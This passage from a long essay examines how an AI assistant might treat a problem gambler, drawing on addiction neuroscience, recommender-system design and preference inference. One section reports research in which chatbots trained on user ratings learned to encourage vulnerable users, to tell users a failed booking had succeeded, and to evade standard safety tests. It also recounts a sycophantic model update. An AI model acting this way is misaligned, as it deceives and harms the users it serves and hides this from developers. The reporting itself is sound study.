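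Unlike a needle exchange, which earns nothing when someone injects, the company behind an assistant may earn more when people use the assistant more, and it could profit directly from gambling if betting firms paid for referrals. Prem and Kshirsagar note that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have announced partnerships to supply data to Google, Perplexity and Grok. Their test does not show that these deals influenced the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the partners they list, yet each company's model must have sent the user to a market at least eight times out of ten, since only two of the 50 runs failed to do so.

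A financial interest would still be a reason for suspicion. Advice to bet a smaller sum can protect a gambler, but it can also keep him betting when he might otherwise have stopped. A firm that profits from his betting has little reason to find out which effect is larger. Clinics have earned trust partly because outsiders measured infections and drug use among their patients. An AI company that wants similar trust could refuse referral fees from gambling firms and let outside researchers test how its assistant treats people who have disclosed a problem.

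### The bet at one in the morning

The assistant would not name a site for the gambler, because that would make a bet more likely without making it safer. It might tell him the odds and what they imply about his chance of losing. If he had already found a site, it would keep talking to him. It could tell him whether the site was licensed and, if not, warn him of the risks.

The assistant would then suggest ways to limit the damage. He could pay the rent first, then gamble with a card loaded with only what he can afford to lose. He could also decide beforehand not to make a second deposit, since people often lose most when they try to win money back. The assistant would mention a gambling helpline once. In the morning it could ask how the night had gone, in a way that would let him admit to a heavy loss.

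If he answered that he wanted not to bet at all, the assistant should stop discussing stakes and help him get through the night without betting.

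## Wanting without liking: what a craving shows about a person's desires

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued since 1993 that addicted people can badly want drugs that they neither enjoy nor think good. If people can want a bet in this way, the gambler's request for a betting site at one in the morning is weaker evidence of what would do him good, because he may not expect to enjoy the bet or even think it worth making. Foddy and Savulescu, by contrast, treat addictive desires as strong but ordinary desires for pleasure.

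Incentive-sensitization theory separates two things that usually go together. "Liking" is the pleasure a person gets from receiving a reward. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull of the reward or its cue. The quotation marks distinguish this pull from wanting in the ordinary sense, as when someone wants to change career because she has thought about it.

### Pleasure on a rat's face

In the 1980s, most researchers thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Addictive drugs raise dopamine, so it seemed that people became addicted because drugs felt unusually good. To test this in animals, researchers needed a measure of pleasure other than how hard an animal would work for something, which is a sign of wanting.

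Berridge studied facial reactions to taste. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats react in much the same way. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that the researchers expected drugs that block dopamine to suppress these signs of pleasure in rats, but the drugs did not. Destroying nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain made no difference either. Rats that had lost 98–99% of it no longer "wanted" sugar, in that they never ate or drank of their own accord, but they still "liked" it, reacting normally when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths.

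The neuroscientist Cindy Wyvell found that raising dopamine produces the reverse pattern. *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) describes her experiments. She taught rats to press a lever for sugar and, in separate sessions, taught them that a certain sound came before free sugar. She then put tiny amounts of amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the brains of some rats and an inert liquid into the others, and tested them with no sugar available.

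Without the sound, the two groups pressed the lever equally often. When the sound came on, both pressed more, but the amphetamine group pressed over four times as often as before and over 50% more often than the other group. The extra pressing stopped when the sound did. The amphetamine rats showed no more pleasure than the others when they tasted sugar.

Holton and Berridge argue that this is very hard to explain by a change in what the rats expected. If amphetamine had made them expect better sugar, they should have pressed more all the time, not just while they heard the sound.

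In another experiment, Wyvell gave rats amphetamine injections, then left them without the drug for ten days. The sound still made them press twice as often as rats that had not had the injections. The drug was no longer acting on their brains, so the earlier doses must have changed how they responded to the sound.

### Why the craving outlasts withdrawal

According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use sensitizes the dopamine system of a susceptible person, making it lastingly more reactive to the drug and its cues. Since dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", the craving grows whether or not the pleasure does.

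Many addicted people keep taking a drug to avoid withdrawal, as an older explanation of addiction held. But withdrawal cannot explain why people relapse months after it has ended, or why cocaine is so addictive when its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild. Withdrawal fades within days or weeks, but sensitization can last for years. Heavy use also produces tolerance, which can hide sensitization for a while after a person stops, so craving can be stronger a month into abstinence than in the first few days.

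The theory does not require pleasure to decline. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the belief that it does, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure falling. They cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The drug user McConnell quotes, who loved using, is therefore not a counterexample, because someone can enjoy a drug very much and still crave it out of proportion to the enjoyment.

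Not everyone who takes drugs becomes sensitized. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and Robinson and Berridge suggest that many people who stop by their thirties or forties never developed strong sensitization. If so, the surveys Heyman used to show that most addicted people recover may provide little information about those who find stopping hardest.

### A model of craving

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, express the difference between learning and "wanting" mathematically. In standard models of learning, the value of a cue is the reward it signals immediately plus the discounted value of what comes next. Zhang and colleagues multiply the immediate reward by a gain factor, κ, which depends on the state of the body. If W(t) is the pull of a cue at time *t*, then

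W(t) = κ·r(t) + γ·V(t+1)

*r* is the immediate reward, as the animal has learned it, and *V* is the learned value of what follows. The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. Hunger raises κ above 1 for food, and a full stomach lowers it. Sensitization raises κ for the drug.

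Suppose an advert makes the gambler think of a bet. With invented numbers, he has learned to value that bet at 10, later bets are worth 5, and γ is 0.8. He could instead play cards with his daughter, which he has learned to value at 20.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of the bet | 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 | 4 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 44 |
| Pull of the card game | 20 | 20 |
| Pleasure from the bet itself | 10 | 10 |

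The card game's pull stays the same because each kind of reward has its own κ. When κ for betting rises from 1 to 4, he chooses the bet, although he will enjoy it no more than before and need not expect to, since κ does not change what he has learned. The extra pull disappears when the advert does.

Someone who saw only his choice would conclude that he now values betting more than the card game. Zhang and colleagues would say that only betting's "decision utility", the value that governs his choice, has risen. The pleasure he expects from betting and the pleasure he gets from it have not changed.

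If κ works separately from learning, a new bodily state should change a cue's pull before the animal has any experience of the reward in that state. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of this in which rats learned to associate one tone with sugar and another with a solution three times as salty as the sea, which they disliked. Researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium overnight, giving them a craving for salt they had never had before. When the rats next heard the tones, before tasting salt again, the salt tone produced at least as much activity as the sugar tone in a part of the brain that responds to cues for reward.

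A negative value stays negative when multiplied by a positive κ, so for reversals like this Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ instead. If the salt's learned value is −1.3 and κ is 5, the natural logarithm of κ is about 1.6 and the new value is about 0.3.

This experiment separates "wanting" from earlier learning but not from pleasure, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because rats short of salt also come to like its taste. The amphetamine experiments provide the evidence that separates "wanting" from pleasure.

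*The Freedom to Choose and Drug Addiction* (Montague, 2014) attributes a rival model to David Redish. In this model, addiction results from faulty learning. Dopamine normally signals that a reward was better than expected, and the signal fades as expectations catch up. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so the brain registers the drug as better than expected every time, and the value it assigns to the drug's cues keeps rising.

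If a person craves a drug because he overestimates how much he will enjoy it, reminding him how disappointing it was last time might weaken the craving. If Robinson and Berridge are right, he may already know that he won't enjoy it much and crave it anyway, so the reminder may not help. The salt experiment supports their view over simple learning models, because the rats' response changed before they could relearn. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate model, in which the animal recalculates the value of its goals in advance, might produce the same result.

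### Gambling on Parkinson's medication

Part of the evidence about people comes from a side effect of treatment for Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses dopamine. Some patients who take dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, develop strong new urges to gamble, shop, binge on food or seek sex.

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They chose patients at random from those attending clinics and interviewed them about these four behaviours, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. Wendling reports in *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD* that 3.5% of those taking dopamine agonists were pathological gamblers, compared with 1.6% of the others. According to Penn Medicine, 17.1% of those taking agonists had at least one of the four disorders, compared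 with 6.9% of the others.

A survey at one point in time cannot show that the drugs caused the gambling, since doctors may prescribe agonists to patients who already differ from other patients. Other evidence makes a causal effect likely. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* describes a study of 411 patients, about 45% of whom developed an impulse control disorder over five years. The disorders became more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs. That study relied on a single item in a general rating scale, which may have counted mild cases. In *Frequency of impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues found that patients who did not take agonists had these disorders about as often as healthy people, so the disease itself is probably not the cause.

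*Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 349 studies and found rates of pathological gambling from 0.5% to 35%, with a median of 3.9%. Patients tend to conceal these behaviours. In one Swiss study, relatives reported hypersexuality in 55% of patients, but only 17% of the patients reported it themselves.

These figures show that a drug acting on dopamine can make some people gamble compulsively, but the drug might have made gambling more fun, so the patients may not be wanting without liking. Robinson and Berridge give more direct evidence from patients who crave their own medication, L-dopa, and take far more than their doctors prescribe. These patients do not necessarily like the drug more than other patients. In a brain imaging study, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released in them was related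 to how much they said they wanted the drug, but not how much they liked it.

If the hypothetical gambler mentioned that he had started taking an agonist, the assistant should tell him that it might be causing the urge and encourage him to speak to his doctor soon. Reducing or stopping the agonist is the most common treatment, and it often works. Someone who thinks the assistant should serve the gambler's choice can agree, because he would need this information to choose.

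### Cocaine users who thought they had a placebo

Laboratory studies also separate wanting from liking in people. Robinson and Berridge report that dopamine-suppressing drugs reduce how much people want rewards but not how much they like them. Parkinson's patients, who have too little dopamine, give sugar and milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness even when they are apathetic about such things.

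In an experiment by the psychologist Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel, or another for salt water. They said that both buttons delivered placebo, and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. An observer would have been wrong to infer from their behaviour that they enjoyed the cocaine, or to rely on their own account of what they had chosen.

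In that experiment, the drug affected a choice between two buttons, with little at stake. The result shows that a drug can guide behaviour without noticeable pleasure, but it does not show that someone would give up his home or marriage for a drug he did not enjoy. Robinson and Berridge suggest only that in a few extreme cases people may crave something they do not like at all. They have produced such a craving in rats by stimulating part of the amygdala whenever the animals touched a rod that gave them a mild electric shock. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

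### What a rat cannot show

A rat's face shows how it reacts to a taste at that moment. The pleasure of gambling may lie in anticipation, company or a story to tell afterwards, and researchers have no sign like lip-licking to measure these. Adults also suppress the expressions that babies make, so most studies of human pleasure depend on ratings. Researchers who compare these studies with work on rats are assuming that a person's rating of a milkshake measures the same thing as a rat's lip-licking.

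"Wanting" is also harder to measure in people. When a rat works to get something, researchers infer that it wants it, but a person may crave a drink all evening and not have one.

Researchers also disagree about which drugs the theory covers. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews evidence that heroin and cocaine appeal in different settings, for both rats and people, and argues that no account with a single mechanism for all drugs can explain this. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) conclude that it can, but acknowledge that this is controversial. The dispute matters here because Frankfurt's addicts were narcotics addicts, and the evidence for the theory is stronger for stimulants such as amphetamine.

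Finally, a rat can crave something but cannot want to resist the craving, so every animal in these experiments is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. The experiments can help explain the force of the unwilling addict's craving, but not his struggle against it.

### Between compulsion and choice

Holton and Berridge use the theory to defend a position between two familiar views of addiction. They argue that one of these, the view that addicted people simply make ordinary choices, gets relapse wrong. People who sincerely wanted to quit and have got through withdrawal are much more likely to take the drug than people who have never used it. If drug use were an ordinary choice, they should be the least likely to take it, since they no longer have withdrawal to face and know better than most people how bad addiction is.

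Holton and Berridge reject the view that addicted people cannot help what they do. William James quoted a drinker who said he would walk into constant cannon fire to reach a keg of rum, but they reply that real addicts would go round or wait for a lull. Airline pilots and anaesthetists are remarkably good at giving up drugs when they face random tests and would lose their jobs for failing one.

Holton and Berridge think a craving falls somewhere between a desire and an intention. People can weigh an ordinary desire against others. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg, for example, can compare it with Moscow, and may lose interest if he decides that Moscow is the better destination. An addict's craving leads him to act without this kind of weighing unless he stops it, and it can persist even when he is convinced that the drug will ruin him.

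People can resist a craving through self-control, but it takes effort. They are more likely to make that effort if they have strong reasons to stop and think they can succeed. Believing that one more time won't hurt, or that they will give in sooner or later, weakens their motivation. Deciding beforehand and not reopening the question also seems to help.

That last point complicates some of the advice in earlier sections. An assistant that asks the gambler at one in the morning to reconsider his reasons for stopping may reopen a question he had settled. It might do better to remind him what he decided and suggest something else to do for the next half hour. It should also avoid telling him he has no control over his gambling, since he may then stop trying to resist.

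Robinson and Berridge call severe addiction compulsive, but they accept that a person can sometimes resist. They compare it to hunger in someone who is starving, who might refuse food once or twice but probably not every time. Suppose a man has a 95% chance of resisting each craving and has 30 cravings in a month. If the cravings are independent, his chance of resisting all 30 is only about 21%. An observer might therefore think he could easily stop after watching him resist one craving, or that he had no control after seeing only his monthly relapses.

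Gambling fits this account less neatly than drugs do. It doesn't itself involve a substance that raises dopamine directly, so Holton and Berridge think a gambler's desire must have begun with something he enjoyed or benefited from. But the desire can persist after he stops enjoying gambling. Uncertainty about the reward may strengthen it, since Robinson and Berridge report that rats are more attracted to a cue that precedes a reward half the time than to one that always does.

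Holton and Berridge conclude that a drug addict's craving is formed irrationally, because the drug produces desire independently of any pleasure or benefit. They do not say this of behavioural addictions. So McConnell's suggestion that a drug's effect on the brain might make a care less authentic could apply to cocaine but not, in general, to betting.

### What follows for someone who has to help

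The evidence weakens one argument for serving the gambler's choice, that his request shows what will satisfy him. The request shows what he is drawn to at that moment, but he may get little pleasure from the bet and may not even expect any. The evidence doesn't weaken the argument that he has a right to decide how to spend his money, because that right never depended on his enjoying the bet.

Even if the addict's craving is poor evidence of what is good for him, his wish to be rid of it may not be good evidence either, so we can't conclude that his second-order desire should win. The snob who wants to lose his love of dance music would be no wiser if he discovered that he got no pleasure from dancing. A brain scan might explain why he dances without settling whether he ought to stop.

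A person can have good reason to pursue something that gives them no pleasure. A woman who sits every evening with a father who no longer recognises her may get little pleasure from it and still think that nothing she does matters more. An assistant that discouraged her because she was not enjoying herself would be wrongly assuming that her time with him is worthwhile only if she enjoys it.

Her devotion depends on what she believes is worthwhile, while a craving persists whatever a person believes, but this difference does not settle which desires a helper should support. Huck's reluctance to hand Jim over also persisted in spite of his beliefs, and it was his better motive. Ordinary appetites also respond little to our judgements. *The Addict in Us all* argues that desires of the same kind as an addict's cravings move everyone, even people whose appetites for food, drink and sex are well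 regulated. An assistant that discounted every desire of this kind would have to discount most people's desire to eat.

So the assistant needs to find out separately whether the gambler enjoys betting and whether he thinks it worthwhile. It could ask him, at a calmer time, about his last few bets. If he says he was bored by the second race but carried on until three, his request for another betting site is a weak reason to give him one. If he says he loved every minute, the assistant has a reason to take his wish to bet seriously, though he may still want to stop.

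The experiments also suggest that the assistant should be careful about what it shows him in the meantime. If cues strengthen the craving, a list of tonight's odds could make it harder to resist, even if the assistant provides it only to show how likely he is to lose. This inference comes from experiments with rats, sounds and sugar, and nobody should be confident about how well it applies to a man reading text on a phone. But the assistant could explain that bookmakers set odds in their own favour without listing the matches he could bet on.

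## What a system learns from users who cannot stop

An assistant can ask the gambler, at a calmer time, whether he enjoyed his last few bets. The systems that choose videos and posts rarely collect such answers and rely mostly on engagement signals, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. If a man keeps watching videos he wishes he could leave alone, each viewing becomes a reason to show him another. Developers can train chatbots on similar signals, so an assistant could also learn to give him more of what he wishes he could resist.

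### From viewing time to the next video

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design of recommender systems from company blog posts, academic papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A quick, rough method then picks about 500 candidates from possibly millions of items. A slower model predicts how the user will respond to each candidate, and a formula combines the predictions into a score. Before showing the highest-scoring items, the system may adjust their order, for example so that one account does not fill the screen.

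Engineers train the predictive models on records of what users did and judge the models by how accurately they predict. By that standard, a model succeeds when it correctly predicts that a man will watch casino clips until three in the morning. *Recommended Selves* explains that the predictions also draw on the behaviour of people who resemble him. Someone who has given up gambling may keep seeing casino clips because people with similar histories still watch them.

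Suppose the simplified scoring rule quoted earlier, from Thorburn and colleagues, has to rank two videos for the gambler. One is a compilation of big casino wins, which he would watch for three minutes and regret. The other is a 30-second clip on how to block gambling payments through his bank, which he would be glad to have seen. These predictions are invented, and the example measures viewing time in minutes because the rule doesn't specify a unit.

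| Prediction | Weight | Casino wins | Payment block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Viewing time in minutes | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the account is fake | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that it is low-quality news | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that it is clickbait | −10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **10.21** | **2.86** |

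The casino video scores much higher, even though he is six times as likely to like the payment video and the rule deducts two points from the casino video for possible clickbait. Viewing time alone gives the casino video 12 points. The payment video would score only 6.5 even if he were certain to like it and comment on it.

The result depends on how heavily the platform weights time. If the same rule measured viewing time in hours, the payment video would win. His regret changes neither score unless he does something the system records. Thorburn and colleagues report that some platforms give a negative weight to signs of disapproval, such as a tap on "See Fewer Posts Like This". Others let an algorithm set the weights to maximise a single measure, such as retention, which is whether users keep coming back.

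### Why longer use can mean lower welfare

Platforms funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness would encourage use they want to stop, if it judged their happiness by how much they used it. The paper compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would move the bowl out of reach.

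In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive System 1 and a reflective, forward-looking System 2 share control of the user. The user views items one at a time. After each item, System 1 makes him continue immediately to the next with probability *p*, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to continue.

After each item, System 2 wants more with probability *q*. Each item is worth *v* to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. With every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

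A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second he has had enough but System 1 keeps him there, for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, and he loses W on each. His expected number of items, T, and his expected welfare, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, he foresees this through System 2 and does not open the app. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

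| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that made its content steadily more moreish would see visits grow from 5 items to 14 and might conclude that users were happier, although their welfare was falling. Visits are longest, at 15 items, when p is about 0.91 and users gain nothing overall. If p rises further, users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

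Better content lengthens visits too. If p is 0 and q rises to 8/9, the user again views nine items, but his welfare is 18, compared with 6 for the nine-item visit in the table. The platform cannot distinguish these visits by their length. Engagement is a good guide to welfare when none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. It can mislead even when users are not impulsive, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

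In the model, a break is an item with little value and little moreishness. Break reminders, like those OpenAI added to ChatGPT, might therefore help most in a feed that is otherwise hard to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, the assumption Watson questioned in Frankfurt's account. Their user also has more control than the unwilling addict, because he stays away whenever he expects a visit to do him more harm than good. That fits the gambler's decision to exclude himself better than his request at one in the morning. Kleinberg and colleagues also acknowledge that moreishness leaves out how past use changes later desires.

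### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure both habit and failures of self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of certain apps over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less apparently weakened the habit, since these participants still used them for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

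The experiment also gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases a person who reached it could not override it immediately. Participants were not paid to use the tool, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept these to the end. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the tool, which is hard to explain if they were already using their phones as they had planned.

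Another result suggests that people don't manage their habits as Becker and Murphy supposed. Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance. A person with full foresight would have started cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Participants correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect on their use. Yet before the payments began, they cut their use by only 12% of what Allcott and colleagues calculated for people with full foresight, and may not have cut it at all.

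Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. That 13% must account for over a quarter of the excess time. A ranking system that gives every minute equal weight will learn disproportionately from the people who find it hardest to stop.

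Even so, the apps may leave people no worse off overall. The brief puts the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. It also cites estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to American users. About 42% of participants did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. Cutting down helped people concentrate but had no statistically significant effect on their happiness, anxiety or depression.

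These participants had volunteered, and the surveys walked them through choosing limits, so simply offering the tool would probably have achieved less. Short videos have become much more popular since 2020, which may have made overuse worse.

### What users say about their timelines

A platform could ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared people's answers with what Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for them. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

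Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm selected their tweets than when they saw tweets in chronological order. Yet participants in Milli and colleagues' study rated the algorithm's selections only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological tweets, and its political selections 0.18 lower. The algorithm's selections also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents.

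Milli and colleagues then ranked each reader's roughly twenty tweets by that reader's own answers and kept the top ten. These selections were less angry and less partisan. They were also less hostile, but mainly because they left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's stated preferences can be sincere without being wise, as Frankfurt acknowledged about second-order volitions. A larger pool of tweets might have given a better result, since Twitter's algorithm had already chosen about half of the tweets being ranked.

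The survey covered which tweets people wanted, but not whether they endorsed wanting them. Their answers may therefore reflect first-order desires more accurately than clicks do, without revealing second-order desires.

Companies can defend engagement as a measure by pointing to retention. Jonathan Stray, one of the three researchers who described the ranking process above, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement* that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention and not universally bad for users. Retention seems a better sign of value than a click, since something that catches people's attention may not keep them coming back for months. But the payments experiment suggests that some people return out of habit.

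### Rewarding a chatbot with a thumbs-up

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings from paid raters, but they can also use ratings from ordinary users, which cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated what a chatbot might learn this way. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to reply more like its highly rated replies and less like its low-rated ones.

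In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a strong temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began encouraging them, and it later advised some users on how to act on the temptation. In another, a chatbot tried to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

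Many real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran versions in which only some users did. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Other differences between the two groups were enough for it to do this, even without a description of these users as gullible.

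A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. When the person in the conversation also gives the rating, training can teach the chatbot to treat different people differently. An assistant that remembers months of conversations has even more information about the user, which could help it recognise what the gambler cares about or what he will rate highly during a craving.

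This kind of harm was hard to detect or prevent. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

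Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the error and began to discourage people from travelling. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, which might have reassured a developer who read it.

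Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward encouragement, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them. The models were also small, although larger ones, with up to 27 billion parameters, became more harmful too.

OpenAI had a milder problem of this kind with the overly agreeable GPT-4o update mentioned earlier, which it withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, its account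 does not establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The gambler could give misleading ratings even if he isn't gullible. At one in the morning, he might give a thumbs-up to an assistant that names a betting site and a thumbs-down to one that reminds him he wanted to stop. If he regrets the bet later, he is unlikely to go back and change his rating. Users in the simulated therapy conversations also rated a single reply before it could have any consequences.

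### The same bets, several explanations

Perhaps a system with enough data could work out which behaviour people regret. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which represents how much he values each action in each situation, and a planner, *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all his biases and lapses. If π is his behaviour, then

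p(R) = π

The observer knows how a person behaves and has to work out their reward function. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If a gambler bets every night, at least four explanations fit.

| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| To bet | He does whatever he most wants at the time |
| Not to bet | He always does the opposite of what he wants |
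| Nothing in particular | He would bet whatever he wanted |
| Not to bet | He usually does what he wants, but fails when he has a craving |

Watching him for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits their data, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The first three explanations in the table are simple because each adds almost nothing to a description of his behaviour. The fourth has to specify when cravings come, how strong they are and how he behaves the rest of the time. A system that favoured simplicity would therefore tend to reject the explanation most people would find plausible. It also couldn't use simplicity to determine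 whether he wanted to bet or wanted the opposite, since reversing both his wants and the way he acts on them makes an explanation hardly any longer.

The mathematical results do not cover every step of this argument. Armstrong and Mindermann cannot prove that the sensible explanation is complex, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. They point out that people from different cultures judge rationality differently, and that one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions.

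People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting rationally. An assistant can learn what the gambler wants only if its developers supply some assumptions of this kind.

### Asking, and building in assumptions

Li (2021), in *Free Will and Machines*, applies Frankfurt's distinction to a machine that learns an addict's preferences by watching him take a drug. The machine would conclude that he wants the drug, and if it became certain, it might stop offering him the choice of not taking it. Li considers the obvious remedy of having the machine ask him which of his desires he wants it to satisfy. Li also thinks the machine should always remain somewhat uncertain about what he wants. A news app, for example, might choose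 one article in twenty without regard to what it has learned, so that a reader who wants to change has something new to click on. This would help the unwilling addict less, because he may have the alternative in front of him every night and still fail to take it.

A system that asks users what they want is still interpreting behaviour, and it has to assume that they know what they want and report it honestly. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that questions can also shape the preferences they are meant to measure. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. The gambler might likewise say yes to "Shall I help you stick to your decision?" and no to "Shall I stop you from betting?" To get a reliable answer, an assistant could ask him more than once, in different words.

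Other methods assume that people make a particular kind of mistake. A common assumption is that mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. This can fail when a person keeps making the same mistake, because a man who relapses into gambling every night looks as though he prefers to gamble. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 in which Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences and biases together. One of the biases was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its value over a short delay but little more over each further day.

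To see how this could help, suppose the gambler divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days he must wait for it. A bet is worth 10 to him when he places it, and keeping the money is worth 15 the day after.

| | Value of the bet | Value of keeping the money |
|---|---|---|
| Two days before the bet | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 | 15/4 ≈ 3.8 |
| At the time of the bet | 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

On Monday he would rather keep the money, so he bars himself from betting, but by Wednesday he would rather bet. The 10 and the 15 are the same on both days, so a system that assumes this kind of discounting can treat his registration and his bet as evidence of the same underlying preferences. It could conclude that he values the money more but finds it hard to wait. That conclusion would be wrong if he had really changed his mind. The system could also mispredict which nights he will bet if his craving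 depended on cues, as "wanting" does, rather than on how soon he could bet.

Recommender-system researchers have tried other assumptions. Milli and colleagues mention a "System 2 recommender" by Agarwal and colleagues, which judges whether recommendations match users' deeper preferences by modeling when users return to the platform. Habit can mislead any measure based on return visits, including this one. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a method, tested on millions of Twitter users, that uses several engagement signals to estimate how much people value content. It needs at least one signal whose relation to value researchers already know. A request to see fewer posts of some kind might serve as that signal, though a person with a craving may be the least likely to make one.

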